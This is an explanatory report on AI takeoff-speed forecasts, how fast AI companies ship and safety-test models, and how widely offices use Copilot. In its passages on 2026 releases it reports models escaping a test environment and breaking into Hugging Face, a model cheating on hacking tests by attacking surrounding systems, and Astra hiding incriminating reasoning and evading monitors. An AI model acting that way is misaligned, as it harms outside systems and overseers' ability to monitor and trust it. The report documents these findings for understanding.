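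Spending also surges when AI starts to look impressive. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a blogger's plain-language account of the model, describes a "wakeup" in which exciting demonstrations persuade investors to put in far more money. Better AI then does more of the work of improving software and chips, and it makes the economy richer, which pays for still larger training runs. The central estimate changes a good deal as Davidson adds these pieces:

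| What the calculation includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| Work done by AI as well | 5 |
| Uncertainty about the inputs | 4 |
| The chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 |

The fall from five years to four comes from a constraint on the inputs. If fully capable AI needs relatively little computing power, the distance to it can't be very large, which lowers the typical distance in the simulations. In the final results, a tenth of the simulated takeoffs last less than about ten months, and another tenth last more than twelve years.

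Davidson described the simple eight-year version as roughly how long takeoff would last if nobody deployed the AI and people "just used them for demos". So use shortens takeoff a lot in Davidson's model, but how much depends on who the users are, because much of the effect comes from AI working on AI software and chips. A law firm that uses AI to summarise contracts contributes only through the money it pays and the growth it adds. If demonstrations are enough to get investors' attention, spending can surge before law firms use AI at all.

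The model also ignores delays between developing AI and deploying it, which weakens one popular reading of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the gradual and rapid views may be less distinct than they seem, because in many versions of the model AI has substantially transformed the world by the time it reaches full human level. But AI would have that effect only if people put the weaker systems to work promptly. If they don't, AI can pass 20%, 40% and 60% while most workplaces change little.

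### What the newer models changed

Computing power and software have both improved faster than Davidson expected, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). His original settings put human-level AI around 2040, but updating the model with newer data moves this to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from the research group Epoch, gives 2034 with its median settings. Faster growth in computing power and software should also shorten the takeoff, since developers would make the same progress in less time.

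The AI Futures Project kept Davidson's idea that AI speeds up its own development but replaced much of the rest of his model. Davidson had estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain, while the new model extrapolates from tests of how long a coding task AI can complete. It also starts at a different point, the *Automated Coder*, an AI that can do all of a leading AI company's programming. It then moves to an AI that can replace all the company's researchers, and ends at superintelligence.

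To get from programming to research, AI needs what the modellers call *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The last stage is explosive if each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take under a year and a half when each takes 70% as long as the last, and nearly four years when each takes 20% longer. With median settings, improvements in taste alone produce the slower pattern, although growing computing power also contributes to progress. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

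Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, adjusted the results for things the model leaves out, such as AI's effect on chip production. He estimated a 30% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. Chan and colleagues lean towards a faster feedback loop. They cite estimates that, once AI does all AI research, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. This assumes that no other bottleneck appears, and they consider the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow progress.

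METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters and offered a model with eight. Changing only the parameter that controls whether progress on longer coding tasks speeds up could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Such sensitivity is a serious weakness in a forecast, though a model with fewer parameters may have the same uncertainty without showing it.

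A mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project dealt with part of the problem. It added two other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the settings for each. The update also allowed for the time it takes to train a new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The group stated that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. On that assumption, it estimates that going from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything will take 1.5 years, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

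The most important change for everyday use is the new starting point for takeoff. Davidson's takeoff begins when AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work. In the newer model, takeoff begins inside an AI company, possibly while most offices are still using AI to tidy up emails. That model now uses revenue from ordinary customers to estimate how capable AI is, but revenue is weak evidence of whether those customers are ready for a takeoff.

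### How much warning people get

Davidson's three years don't tell us how long people would have to prepare, because effects trail behind capability. Imagine that AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2027 and 100% in 2030. If institutions react only when they see effects around them, their warning is

Warning = (year AI could do 100% − year AI could do 20%) − delay before effects appear

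| Delay | Effects of the 20% stage appear | Warning before AI could do 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2028 | 2 years |
| 3 years | 2030 | None |
| 5 years | 2032 | None; effects appear 2 years too late |

Faster diffusion brings disruption forward, but it can still give people more warning of what comes after it. With a one-year delay, a government sees the first large effects on office jobs in 2028, two years before AI can do the rest. With a five-year delay, those effects don't appear until the most capable AI has existed for two years.

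The advantage shrinks if faster diffusion also speeds up AI development. Suppose that cutting the delay from five years to one brings the 100% date forward to 2029. Institutions that wait for visible effects now get one year of warning, which is still better than none. But a regulator that began preparing in 2026 because of test results has one year less to prepare. Rapid deployment therefore tends to help people who need to see a problem before they act, and can hurt those who were already acting.

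Delays may also differ between stages. If weak AI takes five years to spread but the most capable AI takes only six months, as Aschenbrenner's argument about integration suggests it might, the last stage would reach workplaces in mid-2030, before the first had fully arrived. Davidson tentatively expected a more gradual change, guessing that AI that did what people intended would take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because of ordinary delays, caution and resistance from people whose jobs were at stake.

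More warning doesn't guarantee more preparation. The two years in the table help only if institutions can do something useful in that time. Christiano expected that by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, strange things would already be happening and people would probably be alarmed. In response, Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when regulators continued to move slowly and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed.

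### Do frequent releases make a takeoff soft?

Releasing models more often doesn't by itself slow AI progress. If AI goes from 20% to 100% over three years and companies release a model every six months, the public gets six steps of about 13 percentage points each. If AI covers the same ground in six months and companies release a model every month, the steps are the same size, but a school has one month instead of six to deal with each. Astral Codex Ten compares progress that is continuous but fast to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

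Releases could soften a takeoff indirectly by changing when money and chips go into AI. In Davidson's model, takeoffs of less than a year happen mostly when the distance is small and developers still have a lot of room to move existing chips into their largest training runs. Popular products that attract investment early would use up some of that room, leaving a smaller compute overhang for a sudden push later. This is probably the best argument that commercial success makes takeoff softer, though the same early investment would also make powerful AI arrive sooner.

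Product releases also stop being informative if companies keep their best systems to themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use the relevant systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Davidson has suggested that a company close to doing this might prefer to use its computing power to improve its AI rather than serve customers. Its office assistant could keep getting modest updates every few weeks while its internal models became far more capable. To the public, this would look like a soft takeoff until the company released, or lost control of, a much stronger system.

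## How quickly do AI companies ship new models and features?

AI companies release models much more often than they did in 2023, and new models reach existing office products far sooner. Testing before release has probably become shorter too, although the evidence is weaker and companies deliberately delayed several models in 2026. It is harder to tell whether new office products go from announcement to general sale any faster.

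### From the end of training to release

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes what the company did in between. It recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, law and nuclear risk, to look for dangerous abilities and ways around the model's restrictions. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and concluded that it probably couldn't yet. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests that an early version had answered, and used data from ChatGPT, which came out during this period, to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts.

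Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI spent six months fine-tuning GPT-4 for safety and ease of use, while *GPT 4*, a reference page on the model, quotes an eight-month figure from OpenAI's technical paper. The total is eight only if August and March both count as full months. Most later comparisons use six.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine o3, one of its reasoning models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed that testers sometimes had less than a week, and that one of them thought this was a time to be more cautious. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had also promised to give models extra training on specialised data to test how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, but had reportedly done this only with older,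 less capable models. A former employee criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", intermediate versions that developers later change.

OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

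The contrast between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4's six months covered repeated rounds of testing and retraining, while the few days are how long testers had with o3. Testing checkpoints also wasn't new. GPT-4's outside experts worked on early versions, and OpenAI ran an adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release (though it had tested similar versions before that). But the point about automation is only a partial answer, because automated tests can quickly check for a danger somebody has already thought of, while finding an unexpected ability usually takes people with time to experiment.

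OpenAI has reported somewhat longer testing since then. When it launched the GPT-5.6 model family in June 2026, it said it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the models. It released its next leading model, GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after concluding that the model might be dangerously good at hacking.

GPT-4 was released seven months after its training ended. We can't calculate the same figure for Astra because OpenAI hasn't said when Astra's training ended. Such a date may not mean much any more, since OpenAI was already planning and running further training for future versions of Astra while preparing it for release. A released model is then more like a snapshot of a system still in training, and the time since training "finished" depends on which part of the training you count.

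### From one release to the next

The table lists some of the main releases since GPT-4. Most of the dates come from the companies' announcements and release notes. The date for GPT-5.5 comes from ScriptByAI's timeline of OpenAI's products. The software version tracker endoflife.date lists GPT-6.2 Astra's release as 17 November, a day earlier than the date in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

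| Date | Company | Model | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | General release |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | General release |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | General release |
| May 2026 | Google | New model family, presented at its I/O conference | Included Workspace customers |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | General release, interrupted on 12 June |
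| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved partners |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | General release |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | General release |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations |
| 28 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General release |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Software developers |

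OpenAI released GPT-5 almost 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra 13 months after GPT-5. These intervals make the acceleration look simpler than it was, because whole version numbers are partly a matter of marketing. OpenAI released several other important models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3.

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI released a new leading model about every ten weeks. It took 64 days to get from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, another 69 to GPT-6 Astra, and another 75 to GPT-6.2 Astra. This pace is much faster than in 2023, but the gaps didn't shrink over those months. Anthropic took 12 weeks to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and released Opus 5 in between.

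Rival companies' launches also come close together. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An organisation comparing the new models before choosing one would have had four to evaluate at once.

Many of the releases in 2026 made an existing level of ability cheaper, so more releases don't necessarily mean that AI is improving faster. Anthropic described Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price, and released it 45 days after Fable 5. OpenAI marketed GPT-6.1 Sol to developers as nearly as capable as Astra for a fifth of the price per token, and endoflife.date puts its release on 29 September, 26 days after Astra's. These cheaper models may matter more to offices than the leading ones, because a firm that can't justify paying for the best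 model can wait a month or two for one that is nearly as good and that it can afford.

Companies also withdraw models quickly. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT and announced that it was retiring the original GPT-5 models too, about six months after launching them. If a school had spent the autumn term testing GPT-5 and writing rules around its weaknesses, its students would be using a different model by spring.

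### Models that companies held back in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos model because it considered the model too disruptive to release and thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). According to Anthropic's launch post, when a user asks Fable 5 about certain dangerous subjects, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to selected users.

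On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing security concerns. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide at the end of the month, after what Fortune (2026) described as two weeks of work with the government. Newsday reported that Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved.

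OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started with a similar restriction. The government approved each of its first 20 or so users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI agreed to the limited preview at the government's request but said this kind of access shouldn't become the default. The preview seems to have lasted only a couple of weeks. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* puts the general release of the GPT-5.6 family nearly two months before Astra's launch, so the release would have been in early July.

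OpenAI delayed Astra for different reasons. In July it disclosed that some of its models, not including Astra, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

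On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. It also noted that in February Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause training.

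OpenAI used the delay to strengthen and test its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that when testers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard hacking exercises, and Sol tried to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. Some of this improvement came from changes to Astra's training that began well before August, so the extra weeks don't account for all of it.

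The tests also found problems that didn't stop the release. Developers try to catch misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in this reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed both findings on launch day, along with a plan to monitor the model whenever it operates other software.

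The delays were short. Astra came out 69 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, only five days more than the previous gap, and subscribers were due to get it within days of the selected organisations. Competition had not eased, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. Who gets which abilities changed more than the pace of releases. Ordinary customers got Astra without its most advanced hacking skills, which OpenAI kept for a small group of testers, and Anthropic likewise restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners when it released Fable 5.1 to everyone (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

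### From a model's release to office software

Microsoft began adding GPT-5 to Microsoft 365 Copilot worldwide on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. In *Available today*, Spataro (2025) said this was part of Microsoft's ongoing commitment to offer customers OpenAI's latest models within 30 days. Workers with a paid Copilot licence got a "Try GPT-5" button in the chat window and could immediately use the model with their emails, documents and calendars. Microsoft expected people without a licence to get GPT-5 over the following weeks. By 17 September, 41 days after the release, Ohio State University (2025) was telling its students and staff that the free version of Copilot included GPT-5.

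Most businesses couldn't buy Copilot until 1 November 2023, nearly eight months after OpenAI released GPT-4. By 2025, the wait for a new model in offices had fallen to less than a day. However, Microsoft had to build, test and sell a new product in 2023, while in 2025 it only had to change the model inside an existing one.

Microsoft can move existing customers to a new model quickly because the model runs in data centres rather than on the worker's computer. When someone asks Copilot to summarise a report, the program sends the request and the relevant text to Microsoft's servers, where software selects a model to handle it and returns the answer. To introduce a new model, Microsoft changes where the servers send the request. The customer has already signed the contract, connected its files and set up its workers' accounts, and nobody has to install anything. CloudScout's *GPT-5—OpenAI’s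 latest generative-AI system—is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reproduces a notice to administrators, which said that no action was needed but recommended telling users and updating documentation.

Microsoft reported that its own red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had tested GPT-5's reasoning model before the launch for uses such as fraud and writing malicious software. A supplier can therefore add a model to its office software on the day it launches and still have tested it first. Customers can't test the model before then, so a bank that had checked how well the old model summarised loan applications would have to repeat its checks after its staff could already use the new one.

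The change was also less complete than "available today" might suggest. In a comment on Spataro's post, one customer asked when GPT-5 would reach Copilot's notebooks and its simpler tool for building agents. Another complained that Microsoft had emailed all of their users about the launch, and that some of the emails were in Korean even though none of the users were Korean.

In May 2026, Google presented a new model family and its delivery to Workspace together, which suggests that it also treats the model launch and the office update as one event. GPT-5 is still the clearest example of a same-day release, but Microsoft's 30-day promise is a better guide to what its customers can count on.

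Microsoft has since made models easier to replace. In *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026), Satya Nadella described a system that keeps a customer's data, records of earlier work and agents' tools separate from any one model. He argued that "every model is substitutable", so a business can keep working if one disappears. This would presumably appeal to anyone who had come to rely on Fable 5 in its first three days.

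But suppliers can add cheaper models as easily as stronger ones. Nadella said that a small model Microsoft had built itself could give Excel users results comparable to GPT-5.6's on common tasks, at lower cost. If Microsoft sends most everyday requests to such models, OpenAI's best model could be available in Excel on its release day and still handle very little of the work.

### From announcement to general sale

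Microsoft released Copilot to large organisations seven and a half months after announcing it. At the announcement on 16 March 2023, it had 20 test customers and hadn't settled a price. It later ran a larger trial with 600 customers, who "paid a substantial amount for the privilege", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Makes Microsoft 365 Copilot Generally Available* (2023). On 21 September, Microsoft (2023) said the product would be available to large organisations on 1 November, which gave them less than six weeks to budget for it.

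Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft 365 Copilot at GA* (2023) reported that Copilot was priced at $30 per user per month, on top of the existing subscription and with a one-year commitment. Giving it to 1,000 office workers would have cost a firm $360,000 a year. Even at general availability, Copilot wasn't available to everyone. Microsoft planned to support more languages in the first half of 2024 and to offer Copilot to US government customers that summer, and it didn't mention schools and universities.

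Other office features took almost as long that year. The wait for Google's office add-on was five and a half months. A separate feature that let Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, search a user's email and documents came out about five months after the first hints of it. CIO Dive observed that Microsoft was quickly embedding AI in all its products but that businesses still couldn't buy most of the resulting tools. It contrasted them with ChatGPT, which had demonstrated the technology as a free public service.

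Customers weren't ready either. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that organisations had built up years of abandoned files and had lost control of who could open what. Security often depended on nobody knowing where to look. For example, a salary spreadsheet that a manager saved in a folder open to the whole company might do no harm for years, until a clerk asks an AI assistant what people in the sales department earn. Redmond thinks the tools for preventing this are much better now, but still finds it hard to keep track of the changes Microsoft sends out.

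### Software that AI helps to write

If AI writes most of the code, companies should be able to build office features faster. The best-known example is Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which reads, edits and creates files on a user's computer. It is meant for people who don't program, but it grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the agent wrote "pretty much" all of Cowork's code. The product manager, Felix Rieseberg, said the app took about a week and a half to build, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code*.

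This is remarkably quick, but the week and a half doesn't include all the work. The team had already made prototypes and explored ideas, and it could build on an agent that other people had spent much longer developing. The product also wasn't finished. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that Anthropic was offering it as a "research preview", only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month.

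Unlike Copilot's audience in March 2023, those subscribers could use Cowork as soon as Anthropic announced it. But Cowork began as a tool for individuals working with files on their own computers, while Copilot had to search the shared files of whole companies without showing people anything they weren't allowed to see. AI can speed up writing the code for a product like Copilot, but it can't speed up trials with 600 test customers or the approval of a purchase in a firm's annual budget.

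Fast feature releases also predate AI-written software. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software engineering, lists additions to ChatGPT in nearly every month of 2023, including plug-ins and web browsing in May, a tool for running code in July, a business version in August, and voice and image features in September. Browsing stayed in its test phase until October, though, five months after its first release. Cowork is good evidence that AI can cut the time it takes to build a first version, but much weaker evidence about the time it takes to turn that version into a product that a cautious employer will buy.

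### Limits on Copilot Chat

In November 2026 Microsoft began to restrict Copilot Chat, the basic assistant included with ordinary Microsoft 365 business subscriptions, for people without a paid Copilot licence. The limits took effect on 2 November for organisations with up to 2,000 Microsoft 365 user licences and on 9 November for larger ones.

Microsoft hasn't published the limits, which can change during the day. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* that administrators can't see or adjust them. A worker who reaches a limit gets a message saying when the feature will be available again, usually with a way to ask for a paid licence. People with paid licences also have limits, but Microsoft says it has set them so that the vast majority of these users never reach one.

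Microsoft's advice to its software resellers makes the commercial purpose of the limits fairly clear. It described people who hit the limits as "strong candidates" for a paid licence and recommended offering them a trial. The company is also moving towards a basic allowance of computing power for each licence, with extra charges for heavier use. It has repeatedly delayed making these charges the default for new small-business subscriptions and now plans to do so in early 2027.

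These limits restrict how much non-paying users can do with new models, but they don't delay the models' arrival. Dawn Sizer, who runs a firm that supplies Microsoft products, told Millward that she wanted to see which users were getting close to a limit so they could plan for days of heavier Copilot use. Without that information, an employer has good reason not to rely on the free version for important tasks, however good its model is.

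## How quickly do offices take up the AI in their software?

The answer depends heavily on whether uptake means access, paid licences or actual use. Suppliers can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of office workers within weeks, but in July 2026 only about one in fifteen business users of Microsoft 365 had a paid Copilot licence. In surveys, far more people report using some AI tool for work, though most of them use it for only a small part of the week.

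In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 employees, all with a free AI chat window in their office software, so *access* is 100%. The firm buys the full product for 200 of them, so 20% have a *paid seat* (a licence for one worker). In an ordinary week 60 people open it, so *weekly use* is 6%. Ten people, or 1%, rely on it for demanding work such as analysing claims, which is a measure of *depth of use*. A journalist could truthfully report any of these four figures as the firm's adoption of AI.

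### Access and paid seats

Most people who use Microsoft's office software at work have access to some AI in it. Microsoft (2026) told investors in January that it had over 450 million paid commercial seats for Microsoft 365, and eligible plans include Copilot Chat, a free and much more limited version of Copilot. According to Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* (2026), Copilot Chat can search the web and read files that the worker uploads, while the paid version can also draw on the worker's emails, meetings and chats. Someone using the free version to prepare for a client meeting has to find the relevant documents first, which may be most of the work.

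Microsoft has been vague about how many people use Copilot Chat. In January it reported 15 million paid Copilot seats and "multiples more" Chat users in businesses. "Multiples more" literally means at least 30 million people, but it could easily mean 100 million.

The number of paid seats is easier to follow. Microsoft (2026) reported over 20 million in April, and Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million in July, double the January figure. In July the company gave only a growth rate for total Microsoft 365 seats, 6% in a year. From this, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) estimated a total of about 464 million. Redmond's *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (2026) put the total at 470 million in October.

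| 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | All commercial Microsoft 365 seats | Share with paid Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | Over 450 million | 3.3% |
| April | Over 20 million | Over 450 million | 4.4% |
| July | Over 30 million | About 464 million | 6.5% |
| October | No new count | About 470 million | Unknown |

Microsoft added about 10 million seats between April and July, twice as many as in the previous quarter. Some of that growth is probably due to Microsoft's financial year ending in June. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros notes that large deals tend to close then, when customers can get discounts on products the company wants to promote. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, reported that many customers were paying 20 to 40% less than the list price of $30 a month.

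Organizations also buy seats in very large blocks. In July Microsoft announced that NHS England was rolling out Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and that the bank HSBC had committed to 200,000 seats. A few executives can therefore add a million seats in a quarter, but each worker who gets one still has to find a use for the product.

But the 6.5% probably understates adoption among desk workers. Microsoft said its total seats were growing mainly in small and medium-sized businesses and among frontline workers, such as shop staff and nurses, many of whom write few documents. If a quarter of all seats belonged to frontline workers and none of them had Copilot, the share among everyone else would be about 8.6%. That is still a small minority nearly three years after Copilot went on general sale to large organisations.

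### The report that hardly anyone pays

In early July 2026, technology sites reported that fewer than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's commercial customers paid for Copilot, and that most people who had it didn't use it in a typical week. Three weeks later, Microsoft's new count implied a share of 6.5%.

The two shares are consistent because they are for different months. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* used the April count of 20 million seats out of 450 million, or 4.4%. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026) had calculated the same share in April. By the time the figure was in the news, the quarter in which Microsoft sold another 10 million seats had already ended.

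"Customers" was also the wrong word, since the calculation used seats. The consulting firm Accenture is one customer with more than 740,000 Copilot seats. The share of organisations that pay for at least one seat could be much higher than 4.5%, or lower, and we can't determine which from the seat counts.

The claim about weekly use is harder to check. Digital Trends cited surveys of businesses in reporting that 20 to 30% of paid seats were used weekly, which would have been 4 to 6 million people, or about 1% of all commercial seats. It didn't name the surveys, so we don't know which firms they covered or when. If the same proportions held for the July count, there would be 6 to 9 million weekly users, or 1.3% to 1.9% of all seats. These figures exclude people using the free Copilot Chat.

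Microsoft's own statements sound much more favourable. In July it said that customers were reaching "high usage" within days of deployment, compared with months a year earlier. By "high usage" it meant that more than 80% of a customer's users were active in a month, but it didn't say how many customers reached that level. A firm can reach it even if few of its users open Copilot each week. If just over 800 of its 1,000 seat-holders open Copilot once a month, spread evenly across the month, only about 200 open it in any one week.

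Microsoft also said in April that weekly engagement with Copilot had reached the level of Outlook, its email program, and in July that it was "on par with Outlook and Teams". Microsoft didn't define engagement. If it means the share of seat-holders who open the program each week, the figure of 20 to 30% must be badly wrong, because nearly everyone who has Outlook at work opens it every week. If it means how often people use the program once they have opened it, the figure and Microsoft's claims could all be true. UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* counted at least three measures of Copilot use in seven months, and pointed out that Microsoft had published nothing that would let outsiders check the latest one.

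There is no reliable public figure for weekly use of paid Copilot. The low estimate comes from unnamed surveys that may predate improvements to the product, and the high one comes from Microsoft, which sells it.

### Daily use and depth of use

In October 2026 Microsoft stopped giving a seat count, and Nadella instead said that daily users of Copilot had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Millward (2026) noted in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the company disclosed no new user numbers.

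A fivefold rise could take Copilot from one million daily users to five million, or from four million to 20 million. Microsoft had also just combined its chat assistant, agents and coding tool into a single product for businesses and consumers, and Nadella didn't say whether daily users included people on the free version. Some of the quarterly rise may come from the previous quarter's sales. Paid seats grew by about half between April and July, so daily users could have grown by a similar amount in the following months just because workers received the licences their employers had bought.

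The missing seat count doesn't mean sales had collapsed. The number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats was over eight times as high as a year earlier, and Volkswagen had just announced plans to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees.

For depth of use, Microsoft reported in July that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year, and in October that the number of tasks Copilot automated had nearly doubled since July. Both figures suggest that people are doing more with the product, but a worker who shortens twenty emails a day instead of ten isn't using it more deeply. Microsoft also said its compliance software had audited over 50 billion Copilot interactions, but Microsoft 365 for IT Pros dismissed this number as a measure of value because many of the interactions are automated. OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens, which shows a sevenfold gap between power users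 and typical subscribers, has similar problems.

The evidence for programmers is better. GitHub is Microsoft's platform for sharing and reviewing code, and 50 million of its 225 million users used its AI assistant in July. By October, agents were opening more than a third of all pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) on GitHub. That share shows how much of the work involves AI, and no supplier publishes a similar figure for contracts or spreadsheets.

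### What workers report

Office workers can use AI that their employer hasn't bought. A clerk who pastes a difficult letter into ChatGPT on her phone is using AI at work, but Microsoft's figures don't include her. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about 40 times the number of paid Copilot seats. Many of those users are students or people using ChatGPT at home, so the figure doesn't measure office adoption.

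Surveys of workers pick up this kind of use. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a regular online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, weighted to resemble the population. In August 2025, about 55% of respondents used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code) for any purpose, and about 37% of workers used it for their jobs. The polling company Gallup found that in late 2025 about 12% of US employees used AI at work every day, around a quarter used it at least a few times a week, and nearly half never used it. Use has probably risen since then because the models have become much better.

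Bick, Blandin and Deming also asked how much time people spent using these tools, which is probably the best measure of how deeply the whole workforce uses them. In August 2025, it was 5.7% of all working hours. In a 40-hour week, that is a little over two hours for the average worker, including those who don't use AI, or an average of about six hours for the 37% who do. These figures rely on people's rough estimates of how they spend their week, and they don't measure how difficult the work was.

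Measurements based on software records give lower figures for the general population. In its January 2026 report on AI diffusion, Microsoft estimated that 28% of working-age Americans and 16% of people worldwide had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The company bases these estimates on anonymised data from devices that run its software, adjusted for other devices and for internet access. The US figure is about half the 55% in the survey. Some survey respondents may say they use AI when they have only tried it once, and Microsoft may miss people who use it mainly on their phones. The true US figure is probably between the two.

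### Why surveys of firms find less

Adoption looks much lower in the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which runs every two weeks. In September 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI, cited Bureau figures showing that about 9.7% of firms were using AI in early August, up from 3.7% in the autumn of 2023. The share of workers who told Bick and his colleagues in August that they used AI for their jobs was nearly four times as high.

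Much of the gap arises because one survey counts firms and the other counts people. If a town has 90 firms with five employees each and ten firms with 500 each, and only the large ones use AI, then 10% of the firms use it, but those firms employ 92% of the workers. Most American businesses are small, so a survey that gives every firm the same weight will show less AI use than one that counts people, as long as large firms are more likely to use it.

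Survey estimates of AI use also depend on how the question is worded. The Census Bureau originally asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A plumber who drafts invoices with ChatGPT might reasonably answer no, because the service is fixing pipes. In late 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, and the share of firms answering yes rose to about 18%. Nearly all of that increase came from the new wording, so joining the two series would overstate how much AI use grew.

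The person who fills in the form may also not know. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 23% of employees couldn't say whether their organisation had adopted AI. Managers probably know more about official purchases but less about what their staff do on personal accounts. Some staff have good reason not to tell them, if the firm has banned the tools or would give them extra work to fill the time saved.

However, a firm with 10,000 employees can answer yes because one department uses AI to sort invoices, so even the 18% may include many firms where hardly anyone uses it. Adoption also varies widely by industry. According to Anthropic's report, about one in four firms in the information sector, which includes publishing and software, used AI in August 2025, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants.

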